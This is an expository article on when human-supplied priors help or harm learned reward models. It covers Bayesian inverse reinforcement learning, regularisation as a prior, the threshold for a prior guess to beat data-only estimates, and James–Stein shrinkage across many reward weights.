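# When human-supplied priors help or harm learned reward and preference models

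## What a prior is in reward learning, and what it competes with

A reward model is a function, learned from human feedback, that scores outcomes or responses by an estimate of how much people want them. Developers use reward models to train language models and robots, with a training algorithm that adjusts the system's behaviour to raise the score. Because feedback is always limited, designers often add priors, which are assumptions about the reward made before seeing the feedback at hand. A prior can be written as a probability distribution or as something that plays the same role. A good prior can make up for missing feedback, but a bad one pulls the reward model away from what people want, and a system trained on that model then pursues the wrong goal.

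### Learning a reward from choices

People learn rewards from data mostly because they can't write them down. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives driving as an early case. ALVINN, an autonomous car system of the late 1980s, imitated human drivers because good driving is hard to state as a formula. Language models also lack a written reward. The rest of the decision problem is simple (the state is the text so far, and an action appends a token), but nothing outside the model scores an answer for helpfulness.

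The feedback is usually either demonstrations, which record what a person did in each situation, or comparisons, which record which of two options a person picked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to several language models. When asked about the president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Comparisons are popular because judging two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. But a single choice carries little information, because the annotator may have liked the name, the caution or the length.

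To learn from many such choices, one needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level of reward.

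In the simplest reward model, the reward r is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the prompt and the response. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Liu and colleagues point out that this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Maximum likelihood is the standard data-only estimator, meaning it uses no informative prior.

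When people compare two responses, A and B, and choose A in 8 of 10 comparisons, the data-only estimate of the reward difference is ln(8/2), or 1.39. If they choose A all ten times, there is no finite estimate, because every larger difference makes the data more probable. Reward models can easily run into the same problem. Their features usually come from a pretrained language model, which may supply 4,096 or more, and when the weights outnumber the comparisons, some setting of the weights will almost always fit every choice perfectly.

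### Bayes' rule over rewards

Bayes' rule brings in the prior by multiplication:

P(reward | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | reward) × P(reward)

The last factor is the prior, and the one before it is the likelihood. Maximum likelihood uses only the likelihood. The product of the two, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior, a distribution over all the rewards one still considers possible. When people need a single answer, they report either the posterior's mean or its peak. The peak is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

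Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach to learning rewards from demonstrations in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an expert is pursuing from the expert's behavior. Earlier algorithms, such as those in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), returned a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir objected that the data rarely support only one. In their example, an expert keeps returning to a state that leads by chance to one of two others. The reward may come from that state or from one of the two that follow it. A probability distribution over reward functions can represent all of these possibilities.

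"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" assumes that an expert takes an action with probability proportional to exp(αQ). Q is the total future reward of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. With two options, this likelihood has the same form as Bradley–Terry. For the prior, the paper suggests a uniform distribution for someone with no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplacian for problems where most states matter little, and a Beta distribution for problems with a few valuable goals.

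They also tested a prior based on domain knowledge. In simulated adventure games, an agent explored a dungeon for treasure, and the designers expected similar states to have related rewards. For example, whether a door is locked stops mattering once the agent has the chest. A prior that encoded this belief recovered the rewards with clearly less error than uniform and Gaussian priors did. This is early evidence that domain knowledge can help, though they reported error in the reward, not the quality of the resulting play.

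### Regularisation as a prior

Many engineers who would never describe their work as Bayesian use a prior every day. Suppose a designer believes that the reward weights w lie near some value w₀, the prior guess, and expresses this as a Gaussian with variance s² in every direction. The logarithm of that Gaussian is −‖w − w₀‖² / (2s²) plus a constant. Maximising the posterior is therefore the same as minimising

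−log P(feedback | w) + ‖w − w₀‖² / (2s²)

This is the maximum-likelihood objective plus a squared penalty on distance from the prior guess w₀. A more confident designer chooses a smaller s², which makes the penalty steeper. If w₀ is zero, the penalty is ordinary L2 regularisation, which practitioners add to reduce overfitting.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, and one of its methods uses this equivalence. Another trains several small reward models side by side and penalises each for moving away from its own random starting weights. Formally, those weights are also prior guesses, but they don't represent anyone's beliefs and are used to keep the models different from one another.

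The table shows the size of the effect for the earlier pair of responses. It gives the estimated reward difference when people choose A in 80% of comparisons and the prior variance is 1.

| Estimator | 8 of 10 choose A | 80 of 100 choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Prior guess 0 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| Prior guess 2 | 1.63 | 1.42 |

The prior matters a good deal with ten comparisons but little with a hundred. The true difference, which is unknown, determines which estimate is closest to the truth. In simple cases, we can calculate exactly how close the prior guess must be to the true difference for the prior to improve the estimate.

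Training code commonly minimises the average loss per comparison plus a regularisation penalty with a fixed coefficient. This penalty acts as a prior that gets stronger as comparisons are added. Multiplying the objective by the number of comparisons gives the total loss plus a penalty that grows in proportion to that number, so more data does not reduce the penalty's relative influence. For the penalty to represent a fixed prior, its coefficient must be inversely proportional to the number of comparisons.

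### Four places to put a belief

A prior is most explicit when it is a distribution over reward weights. Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) uses such a prior for a simulated racing driver. It centres the prior for the "reach the goal" weight on 1 and the priors for speed and for leaving the track on 0. This encodes the knowledge that a racing driver wants to finish, and leaves the driver's other preferences to be learned from the data.

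A designer can also write a reward by hand as a best guess at what is wanted. This proxy reward might be a set of unit tests for code, or half a point for each instruction that an answer obeys. It serves as a prior when learning then corrects it, and using it without that correction amounts to holding the prior with total confidence.

People can also supply a prior as written criteria, which is common for language models. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and a judge, usually a language model, scores answers against the list. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a model generates the rubric and a judge with tools applies it. Written criteria are easy to read and argue about, but they have no stated variance, so it is hard to tell how much contrary feedback should outweigh them.

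The human model is the easiest of the four to overlook. It is the assumed rule that links a person's reward to their observed choices, and Bradley–Terry is one example. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the Bayesian framework accepts any such rule, and that each rule produces a different likelihood. A human model therefore determines the likelihood and isn't strictly a prior over rewards. It belongs here because a person supplies it before seeing the data and it changes the learned reward. A mistake in it can also distort how the model interprets every new observation in the same direction.

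### Data-only estimates have priors too

A human-supplied prior competes with other assumptions rather than with pure data, because an estimator that uses only data also needs assumptions. For example, a reward built on certain features can't represent a preference about anything those features leave out. The model's architecture also determines how a judgement about one answer carries over to others.

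Even a uniform prior over rewards can imply a strong assumption about choices. Under Bradley–Terry, a prior that spreads belief evenly over reward differences from −5 to 5 puts 60% of its probability on pairs where people agree on the favourite more than 88% of the time. A method can also assume a prior without stating it. Choi and Kim showed that five earlier algorithms, none of them presented as Bayesian, return MAP estimates, four with a uniform prior and one with a Gaussian.

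For language models, the largest inherited assumption is pretraining. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing an existing language model's output layer with one that produces a score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every word in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships. When one developer trained a reward model on each using the same preference data, the top answers were variants of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

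Those were finished models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two families narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never closed. On a second dataset, reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. One-word answers show only a little of a model's values, and these experiments tracked only two kinds of value. Still, the starting weights shaped the result and lost influence as data arrived, much as a prior does.

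A reward model's starting point affects its ability as well as its values. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that on mathematics the choice of base model mattered far more than the choice of preference data. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat ones ten times larger built on Llama. So a designer who decides against adding a prior will realistically still have one, either a vaguer prior or one inherited by accident from someone else's training run.

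### What "better" can mean

One can judge an estimated reward by its distance from the true reward, by how well it predicts people's choices, or by the true value of the behaviour it produces. These measures often give conflicting results, and a prior can improve one without changing another.

Choi and Kim reported both reward error and behaviour in simulated grid worlds where they had set the true reward. With 36 reward weights, replacing a uniform prior with the correct Gaussian cut the error in the weights from 4.45 to 0.83 but didn't improve the behaviour, whose shortfall from the expert's value went from 0.13 to 0.16. With 576 weights, the same correct prior improved both, and the shortfall fell from 1.06 to 0.40. This is partly because many errors in a reward don't affect the best course of action. Doubling every weight, for instance, doesn't change the optimal behaviour. Weights close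 to the true ones can also produce poor behaviour. In the smaller problem, maximum margin planning got within 0.85 of the true weights, but its behaviour fell short by 10.74.

Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it ranks the preferred answer higher. Accuracy can miss the effect of a prior entirely. After ten comparisons, the three estimators in the table above put the chance of choosing A at 80%, 71% and 84%, but they have identical accuracy because they all rank A over B. Telling them apart requires a measure of calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *RewardUQ* reports both accuracy and calibration.

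How well accuracy predicts good behaviour depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but above a moderate score the trained language models were about equally good. Some high-scoring reward models did badly when they and the language model being trained had started from different fine-tuned versions of Llama.

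*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly equal scores to the answers a language model is likely to write, which leaves almost no signal for training.

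Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, showed that scoring a mediocre answer too low can even speed up learning, because it stops the language model from settling on that answer. They then trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of accuracy designed to ignore harmless mistakes.

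Much of the statistical theory of priors concerns estimation error, which has convenient formulas, while reward-model benchmarks mostly report accuracy. Developers care about the resulting behaviour, but outside a simulation they can't measure its true value directly, because that would require the reward function they are trying to learn.

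## How accurate a prior must be to beat the data alone

There is an exact rule for when a prior reduces the error in estimating a single number, such as the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B. In *Toward a reconciliation of the Bayesian and frequentist approaches to point estimation* (1994), Francisco Samaniego and D. Reneau compared an estimate that uses only the data with one that mixes the data with a prior guess. They held the truth fixed and worked out which combinations of guess and confidence in that guess beat the data-only estimate. In *A Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Estimation*, Samaniego (2010) calls the search for the boundary between priors that help and priors that don't the threshold problem.

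### Deriving the threshold

Call the truth θ, the data-only estimate D and the prior guess g. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, start from two assumptions. D is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples, and has variance σ². The Bayes estimate B is a weighted average of D and g:

B = aD + (1 − a)g

The data weight a can range from 0, which ignores the data, up to but not including 1, which would ignore the guess. Combining a sample mean with a Gaussian prior, or a sample proportion with a Beta prior, gives an estimate of this form.

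Mean squared error is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. It equals the estimate's variance plus the square of its bias. D has no bias, so its mean squared error is σ². In B, the factor a shrinks the variance to a²σ², while the guess adds a bias of (1 − a)(g − θ). Therefore

mean squared error of B = a²σ² + (1 − a)²(g − θ)²

B beats D when this is smaller than σ², which rearranges to

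(1 − a)²(g − θ)² < (1 − a²)σ²

Because 1 − a² equals (1 − a)(1 + a), dividing both sides by (1 − a)²σ² leaves

Δ < (1 + a) / (1 − a), where Δ = (g − θ)² / σ²

Δ is the squared error of the prior guess divided by the variance of the data-only estimate. A guess that misses the truth by two standard errors has a Δ of 4.

Hoff (2013), in *Bayes estimators*, derives the same boundary for a guess of zero. Shrinking an estimate towards this guess is L2 regularisation with a single weight, so the inequality also gives how far the true weight can be from zero before regularisation does harm.

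### Wrong and stubborn

The right-hand side of the threshold is always at least 1, so a guess within one standard error of the truth beats the data-only estimate at any weight, even at a = 0, where the designer ignores the data. With few observations, the data-only estimate is so noisy that a decent guess has less expected error.

The right-hand side also grows without limit as a approaches 1. It is 3 at a = 0.5, 9 at a = 0.8 and 19 at a = 0.9. So any guess, even an arbitrary number, reduces the error if its weight is small enough. If the guess has a very small weight ε, the variance falls by about 2εσ², while the squared bias rises by only ε²(g − θ)². For small enough ε, the fall in variance is larger than the rise in squared bias.

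Combining a guess with the data helps little when the guess is far from the truth. With the best possible weight, the mean squared error of the combined estimate B is σ²Δ/(1 + Δ), where σ² is the mean squared error of the data alone and Δ is the square of the guess's distance from the truth in standard errors. A guess ten standard errors from the truth has a Δ of 100, so even someone who knew the ideal weight would cut the error by only 1%.

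A designer does worse with a prior than with the data alone when the guess is poor and gets too much weight, which Neath and Langenfeld call being "misguided" and "stubborn". The loss can be large because, at a fixed weight, the error of B grows with the square of the guess's error, while the error of D is the same wherever the truth lies. When D is normally distributed, no estimator has a lower worst-case error than D. A designer who cares only about the worst case is therefore better off without the prior.

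### Ninety-nine guesses about a novel

Samaniego tried the theorem on 99 students. He asked them what proportion of the first words on the 758 pages of an edition of Somerset Maugham's *Of Human Bondage* were long, meaning six letters or more. Each student gave a guess and a data weight. The competing estimate was the proportion of long first words in a random sample of 10 pages.

The true proportion was 228 out of 758, or 0.3008. The sample proportion has variance 0.3008 × 0.6992 / 10 = 0.02103, so its standard error is 0.145. Any guess between about 0.16 and 0.45 is within one standard error and beats the sample proportion without using any data, and 66 of the 99 students made such a guess. Another 22 guessed less accurately but still beat the sample proportion because they put enough weight on the sample. In total, 88 students beat it and 11 did not.

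One of the winners guessed 0.73, more than double the truth. This student gave the data a weight of 0.8, for which the threshold is 9, and the guess had a Δ of about 8.8. The student won very narrowly, with a mean squared error of 0.0208 against 0.0210 for the sample alone. A win this small adds as much to the figure of 88 as a large one, and the figure doesn't show how badly the other 11 lost.

Neath and Langenfeld repeated the contest with interval estimates, which give a range meant to contain the truth. The data-only 95% interval is D ± 1.96σ. The Bayesian interval, B ± 1.96σ√a, is shorter and has a different centre. The scoring rule penalizes an interval for its length and, if it misses the truth, in proportion to how far it misses. With Bayesian intervals, 90 of the 99 students beat the data-only interval. Beating it without data was much harder than in the first contest, because the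 guess had to be within about 0.017 of the truth, which only nine students managed.

The scoring rule penalizes short intervals only lightly when they narrowly miss. Of the 90 winning intervals, 14 had less than a 95% chance of containing the truth. The lowest chance was 69%, for a student who guessed 0.11 and gave the data a weight of 0.3. That interval was a little over half as long as the data-only one, which was short enough to outweigh the extra misses in the score. A prior can therefore improve the estimate and still make its user overconfident. For someone who wants a safety margin, a 95% interval that misses about three times in ten is unsuitable, however short it is.

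### Counting a prior in comparisons

The data weight changes with the amount of data, so it's easier to describe a prior by the number of comparisons it is worth. For a proportion, Hoff explains that a Beta(α, β) prior has the same effect as α earlier choices of A and β earlier choices of B. The prior guess is α/(α + β), and the prior's size is m = α + β. After n real comparisons, the data weight is n/(n + m). The student who guessed 0.73 and gave the data from ten words a weight of 0.8 was treating that guess as worth 2.5 words.

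Let s² be the variance of a single observation, so that σ² = s²/n. Substituting n/(n + m) for a turns the threshold into

(g − θ)² < s²/n + 2s²/m

The term s²/n shrinks as comparisons accumulate, while 2s²/m stays constant. If the squared error of the guess is below 2s²/m, the prior beats the data alone at every sample size. If it is above, the prior helps at first but hurts once n is large enough. The 0.73 student's guess had a squared error above 2s²/m, and with 14 words in the sample instead of 10, the same guess at the same size would have done worse than the data alone.

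The average of m real comparisons has an expected squared error of s²/m. A prior of size m is safe at every n if its guess has at most twice that squared error, which means the guess can be about 1.4 times as far from the truth as the average typically is.

The data-only estimate becomes as accurate as the guess when s²/n = (g − θ)², so the guess is worth k = s²/(g − θ)² comparisons. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) similarly defines the equivalent sample size of a language model's predictions as the smallest training sample with which a chosen algorithm predicts people's behaviour at least as accurately. For a single number, the error of B is smallest when the prior's size m equals k, whatever the value of n, and a designer can set m as high as 2k without ever doing worse than the data alone.

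The size of a prior reflects the confidence placed in it, which can be quite different from its actual benefit. *Being an informed Bayesian* (Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae, 2014) measured the benefit as the number of extra observations that an analysis with a default prior would need to do as well, a number that can be negative. In one simulation, the true mean was 1, each observation had variance 1, and the prior had a size of 4. A guess of 1.5 has the same squared error as an average of four observations would, and the prior was worth four observations. With a perfect guess, it was worth about six. A guess of 3 was equivalent to losing about nine of the 20 real observations. Reimherr and colleagues found that the resulting error was about double that of the sample mean, on a measure that also includes the posterior's own variance. On mean squared error alone, the formula for B gives nearly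 triple.

Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2020), in *Quantification of prior impact in terms of effective current sample size*, raise the same problem for priors built from historical data. If a prior's size is the number of historical observations behind it, that size doesn't reflect any information lost when new data disagree with the old.

### An example with a preference rate of 0.7

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, and a designer with no opinion about the pair guesses 50%. The guess has a squared error of (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04, and a single comparison has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The guess is therefore as accurate as the average of 0.21/0.04 = 5.25 comparisons. Adding a prior centred on 50% does not increase the expected squared error at any sample size, provided the prior's weight m is at most 10.5 comparisons.

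The table compares priors of sizes 10 and 20. The second column gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of the data-only estimate, in percentage points. The other columns show how much each prior changes the mean squared error.

| Real comparisons (n) | Data-only typical error | Prior worth 10 | Prior worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.5 | −47% | −35% |
| 11 | 13.8 | −25% | −0.2% |
| 20 | 10.2 | −13% | +20% |
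| 42 | 7.1 | −5% | +29% |
| 100 | 4.6 | −2% | +22% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | −0.1% | +3% |

The prior worth 10 comparisons beats the data alone at every n, though its advantage soon becomes negligible. The prior worth 20 beats the data alone up to n = 11 and does worse after that. Its relative harm peaks at about 29% near n = 42 and then shrinks.

The larger prior's early gains are much bigger in absolute terms than its later losses. At n = 5 it cuts the typical error from 20.5 points to 16.5, while at the point where its relative harm is greatest it raises the error from 7.1 points to 8.0. A designer who expects only a handful of comparisons, and can tolerate slightly more error later on, might reasonably prefer it to no prior.

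The harm looks worse when measured in comparisons than as a percentage. At n = 42, the larger prior leaves an estimate about as accurate as 32 or 33 comparisons would give without a prior, so it wastes nearly ten. At n = 1,000 it wastes about 33, and the number levels off near 36 as n grows. The percentage loss shrinks because 36 comparisons are a small part of a large dataset.

All this assumes that m stays fixed. With the fixed-coefficient penalty common in training code, m grows with n, so the bias never shrinks and the relative harm keeps growing as data accumulate.

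The safe size also depends heavily on the true rate. A prior centred on 50% is safe up to 198 comparisons when the true rate is 55%, up to 48 when it is 60%, and up to barely one when it is 90%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined large datasets in which people compare the output of generative models and found that most comparisons have preference margins so small that detecting them takes far more judgements than evaluators usually collect. For questions this close, a fairly strong prior at 50% is hard to beat. It would do badly on lopsided questions, such as whether people want help with an obvious scam, but a designer would presumably not guess 50% for those.

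### How much data there is to compete with

Whether a prior of size 20 helps or hurts depends on n, which can be tiny when a reward model has to fit one person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 1,287 users from the PRISM dataset, who average six dialogues each. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses three preference pairs per user, after finding that accuracy on one dataset rose from 60% with one pair to 73% with three and then stopped improving. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), human participants made 10 comparisons in a food task and 20 in an image task, partly to keep the effort manageable.

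With three or six comparisons, even the overconfident prior in the example is well inside the range where it beats the data alone. However, the theorem covers one number, and a person's tastes involve many. Six dialogues may contain one choice relevant to some of them and none relevant to others, which makes the effective n even smaller. A prior over several weights can also be right about some and wrong about others, a problem that doesn't arise with a single number.

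A reward model for the general public might learn from hundreds of thousands of comparisons. If they all helped estimate a single number, a prior worth 20 comparisons would hardly matter.

### Other measures of error

Squared error treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad. *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Estimators under Asymmetric Loss* (Samaniego, 2010) gives the example of building a dam, where overestimating peak water flow wastes money and underestimating it may flood a town. Reward models have a similar asymmetry, because training pushes a system towards whatever the reward model scores highest. An overestimate steers the system towards the overrated behaviour, while an underestimate only steers it away from the underrated one. When errors in the two directions do different amounts of harm, Δ alone can't determine whether using the prior beats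 using only the data, because squaring the prior guess's error removes its sign.

Squared error also gives only a small penalty to probabilities that are wrongly close to zero. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that repeatedly chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. The agent starts with a Beta prior and learns how often its environment rewards each action. The paper measures the agent's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows without limit as the agent's probability for something that does happen approaches zero. Suppose people want the task completed in 20% of cases. If the agent's probability of completing it drops from 1% to 0.01%, the squared error rises only from 0.036 to 0.040, but the divergence triples from 0.43 to 1.34. Brennan and colleagues treat an outright prohibition as the limit of an ever stronger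 prior. A prohibition can be worth having when a single violation would end a deployment, but if it is mistaken, the divergence has no upper bound.

Whether a prior beats the data alone also depends on the scale. The example estimated a preference rate, whereas a reward model estimates a difference in rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rate of 0.7 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85. At that rate, ten comparisons are unanimous about 3% of the time, and the data-only estimate of the reward difference is then infinite. Its expected squared error is therefore infinite too, and any prior that keeps the estimate bounded beats it, however inaccurate the prior is. The theorem's assumption that the data-only estimate is unbiased and has finite variance fails here, and beating this estimate does not show that a prior is accurate.

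Reimherr and colleagues found that a prior's effect can depend on the scale of the quantity being estimated, even when every estimate is finite. They simulated waiting times with a true mean of 0.5, which is a rate of 2. With the same prior and the same 20 observations, the prior improved the estimate of the rate as much as about 13 extra observations would, but worsened the estimate of the mean as much as losing about five would. A prior on a reward model could likewise improve predicted choices while making the estimated rewards less accurate.

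### Choosing a size without knowing the truth

The inequality contains θ, which the person choosing the prior doesn't know, so they can't use it to confirm in advance that a particular prior will beat the data alone. Samaniego could judge his students' priors only because he could calculate the true θ by checking every page of the novel.

When a designer supplies priors of the same size for many similar questions, the priors help overall if the average squared error of the guesses is below s²/n + 2s²/m. The same threshold applies because mean squared error is already an average. The designer needs to know roughly how wrong the guesses tend to be, but doesn't have to be right about any single question. One way to set m is to ask how many real comparisons one would trade for the guess, then choose a number on the low side. Setting m too low only loses some of the benefit, but setting it to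 more than twice the right value eventually makes the estimate worse than having no prior. The designer can also estimate the weight from the data, although those methods introduce errors of their own.

An unbiased data-only estimate is also a fairly weak baseline. Hoff proves that under squared error no Bayes estimate is unbiased, except in the degenerate case where its expected error is zero, so the theorem always compares an estimate that shrinks towards some value with one that doesn't shrink at all. In practice, reward models already shrink towards zero or towards the tendencies of a pretrained language model. When two priors have the same size, the one with the more accurate guess does better. A designer's prior may therefore easily beat unregularised maximum likelihood and still be worse than the inherited prior it replaces.

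The word-length experiment is weak evidence of how well people can guess human values. The students had been reading English for most of their lives, their question had one correct answer, and nobody had a stake in it. Their guesses also only had to beat an estimate from a sample of ten. With 100 pages, the standard error would have been 0.046, and a guess would have needed to be within that distance of the true value to beat the data. Values also differ between people, and no one can check a guess about them by counting.

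In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) come closer to answering this question with real choices, although their guesses came from a language model. They asked it to estimate people's trade-offs, such as how much a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour, and converted the answers into a Gaussian prior over the weights of a choice model. They tested the prior on seven datasets of people choosing transport, cars, beer and credit cards. Before any of a person's choices were observed, it predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior of the same width centred on zero. The two largest gains are partly due to a weak baseline, because the zero-centred prior did worse than chance on those datasets. On three of the seven datasets, the gap in accuracy closed after a single observed choice.

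Arcanjo and colleagues also fitted models to surveys of other people, increasing the survey size until the fitted models predicted better than the language model's guesses, which served as the prior. On log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, the guesses did as well as a survey of between about 6 and 40 people. On accuracy, they matched a survey of at most about six people in every dataset except the one on beer. The guesses are therefore useful for a new product with no customers, but a poor choice for anyone who can afford a small survey.

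The language model was much worse at judging its own confidence. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range around each guess, but the ranges were so narrow that the estimates barely changed in response to people's choices. They had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the estimates improved as fast as they did under a prior with a fixed width. For a single number under squared error, a prior that is too narrow by a factor of more than 1.4 does worse than the data alone once there is enough data. The comparison is loose, because these priors cover several weights and the score was log-loss, but 16 is far above 1.4. They ultimately ignored the stated ranges and used one width throughout, which they had chosen on the Swiss travel data.

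## Priors over many reward weights at once

A reward model usually has many weights, and a designer's guesses may be accurate for some and wrong for others. For example, a robot's designer may know how much people mind a spilled drink but misjudge how close they will let the robot come to a laptop. A prior built from these guesses lowers the total error only if the accurate guesses reduce error by more than the wrong ones increase it.

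### Adding up the gains and losses

Suppose the data give an independent estimate of each reward weight. For reward weight j, let σ_j² be the variance of the data-only estimate, a_j the data weight and d_j the distance between the prior guess and the truth. The error formula that Neath and Langenfeld give for one number applies to each reward weight separately, so the Bayes estimate has a total expected squared error of

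Σ [a_j²σ_j² + (1 − a_j)²d_j²]

The data-only estimate has a total error of Σσ_j². The prior therefore lowers the total when

Σ [(1 − a_j²) × σ_j²] > Σ [(1 − a_j)² × d_j²]

The left side is the variance that the prior removes, and the right side is the squared bias that it adds.

With five reward weights, each with σ² = 1 and a = 0.5, the prior removes 0.75 of variance from each, or 3.75 in total. If the designer guesses four of them exactly but misses the fifth by 4, the miss adds 0.25 × 16 = 4 of squared bias. The total error rises from 5 to 5.25 because this one bad guess adds more error than the prior removes from all five weights. Missing every weight by 1.5 would have given a total error of only 4.06, because squaring makes one large mistake add more error than several moderate ones.

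The designer could have prevented the loss by being less confident about the fifth guess. With a data weight of 0.9 on that guess alone, the total error falls to 1.97. The designer has to know which guess is doubtful, but not the right value.

The total error can also be low when the error on one reward weight is serious. If there were 20 reward weights and the designer again misjudged only one, by 4, the prior would cut the total error from 20 to 9. But the error on the misjudged weight would be 4.25, compared with 1 from the data alone. That matters a great deal if this weight controls how close a robot carries a knife to a person.

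In practice, the estimates are rarely independent. Longer answers tend to be more detailed, so comparisons may pin down the sum of the reward weights for length and detail more precisely than either weight alone. Suppose both true weights are 1 and the data establish only that they add up to 2. A designer guesses 2 for length and 1 for detail, with equal confidence in each. The posterior means are 1.5 for length and 0.5 for detail. The designer's guess for detail was correct, but the error in the guess for length pushed the estimate for detail below its true value.

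### Letting the data choose how much to shrink

The best weight to give the data depends on how wrong the designer's guesses are, which the designer doesn't know. With three or more reward weights, the data can help set the data weight. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, trace this idea to Charles Stein, who showed in 1955 that separate sample means are not the best way to estimate three or more normal means. Moving all the sample means towards a fixed point can lower the total expected error whatever the true means are.

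The best-known method is the James–Stein estimator. For p reward weights whose data-only estimates D have equal variance σ², and for any fixed set of guesses g, it uses the common data weight

a = 1 − (p − 2)σ² / ‖D − g‖²

Here ‖D − g‖² is the squared distance between the data-only estimates and the guesses, summed over all the reward weights.

If the designer knew the total squared error of the guesses, ‖d‖², the best common data weight would be 1 − pσ² / (‖d‖² + pσ²). The denominator is the average value of ‖D − g‖² over repeated samples, so the observed ‖D − g‖² roughly indicates how wrong the guesses are. The James–Stein formula replaces the unknown denominator with this observed value and uses p − 2 instead of p in the numerator, so guesses far from the data get little influence.

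Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012) state in *Reversing the Stein Effect* that, for normally distributed estimates, this estimator has a lower total expected squared error than the data alone, whatever the true weights are and whatever fixed guess is used. No estimator can do this with only one or two reward weights. The table shows the total error for the five reward weights in the earlier example.

| Prior guesses | Data only | Prior with a = 0.5 | James–Stein |
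|---|---|---|---|
| All exact | 5 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Each off by 1 | 5 | 2.50 | 3.66 |
| One off by 4, the rest exact | 5 | 5.25 | 4.48 |
| One off by 10, the rest exact | 5 | 26.25 | 4.91 |

The fixed prior does better when the guesses are good, but its losses have no limit when they are bad. James–Stein gains less from good guesses but limits the losses from bad ones. A designer's prior therefore has to be more accurate to beat James–Stein than to beat the data alone. In this example, a prior with a = 0.5 beats the data if the squared errors of its guesses add up to less than 15, but it beats James–Stein only if they add up to less than about 12. Vestrup and Samaniego compared Bayesian and frequentist shrinkage in a 2004 study that Neath and Langenfeld cite, and Samaniego later extended the threshold problem to several parameters.

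The James–Stein estimator guarantees a lower expected squared error only for the total across all the reward weights. When one guess is off by 4, the expected squared error on that weight rises from 1 to 1.59, while the error on each of the other four falls to 0.72. De Luca and Magnus examine the full matrix of squared errors in *Weak versus strong dominance of shrinkage estimators* and find that Stein's result is then no longer paradoxical. A designer who cares much more about one reward weight than the others can't rely on a guarantee about the total error.

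The designer must also choose the guesses without looking at the data. Perlman and Chaudhuri illustrate this with a lost starship whose crew want to estimate the position of a space station. The crew use their own position as a noisy measurement of the station's, and propose shrinking it towards a crew member's home planet. But the home planets are scattered evenly around the ship, so choosing one at random adds no information about the station, and shrinking towards it is more likely to increase the error than to reduce it. A designer who reads the preference data and then invents a prior around it may lose the guarantee too. Some targets calculated from the data are safe, such as the average of all the estimates when there are at least four.

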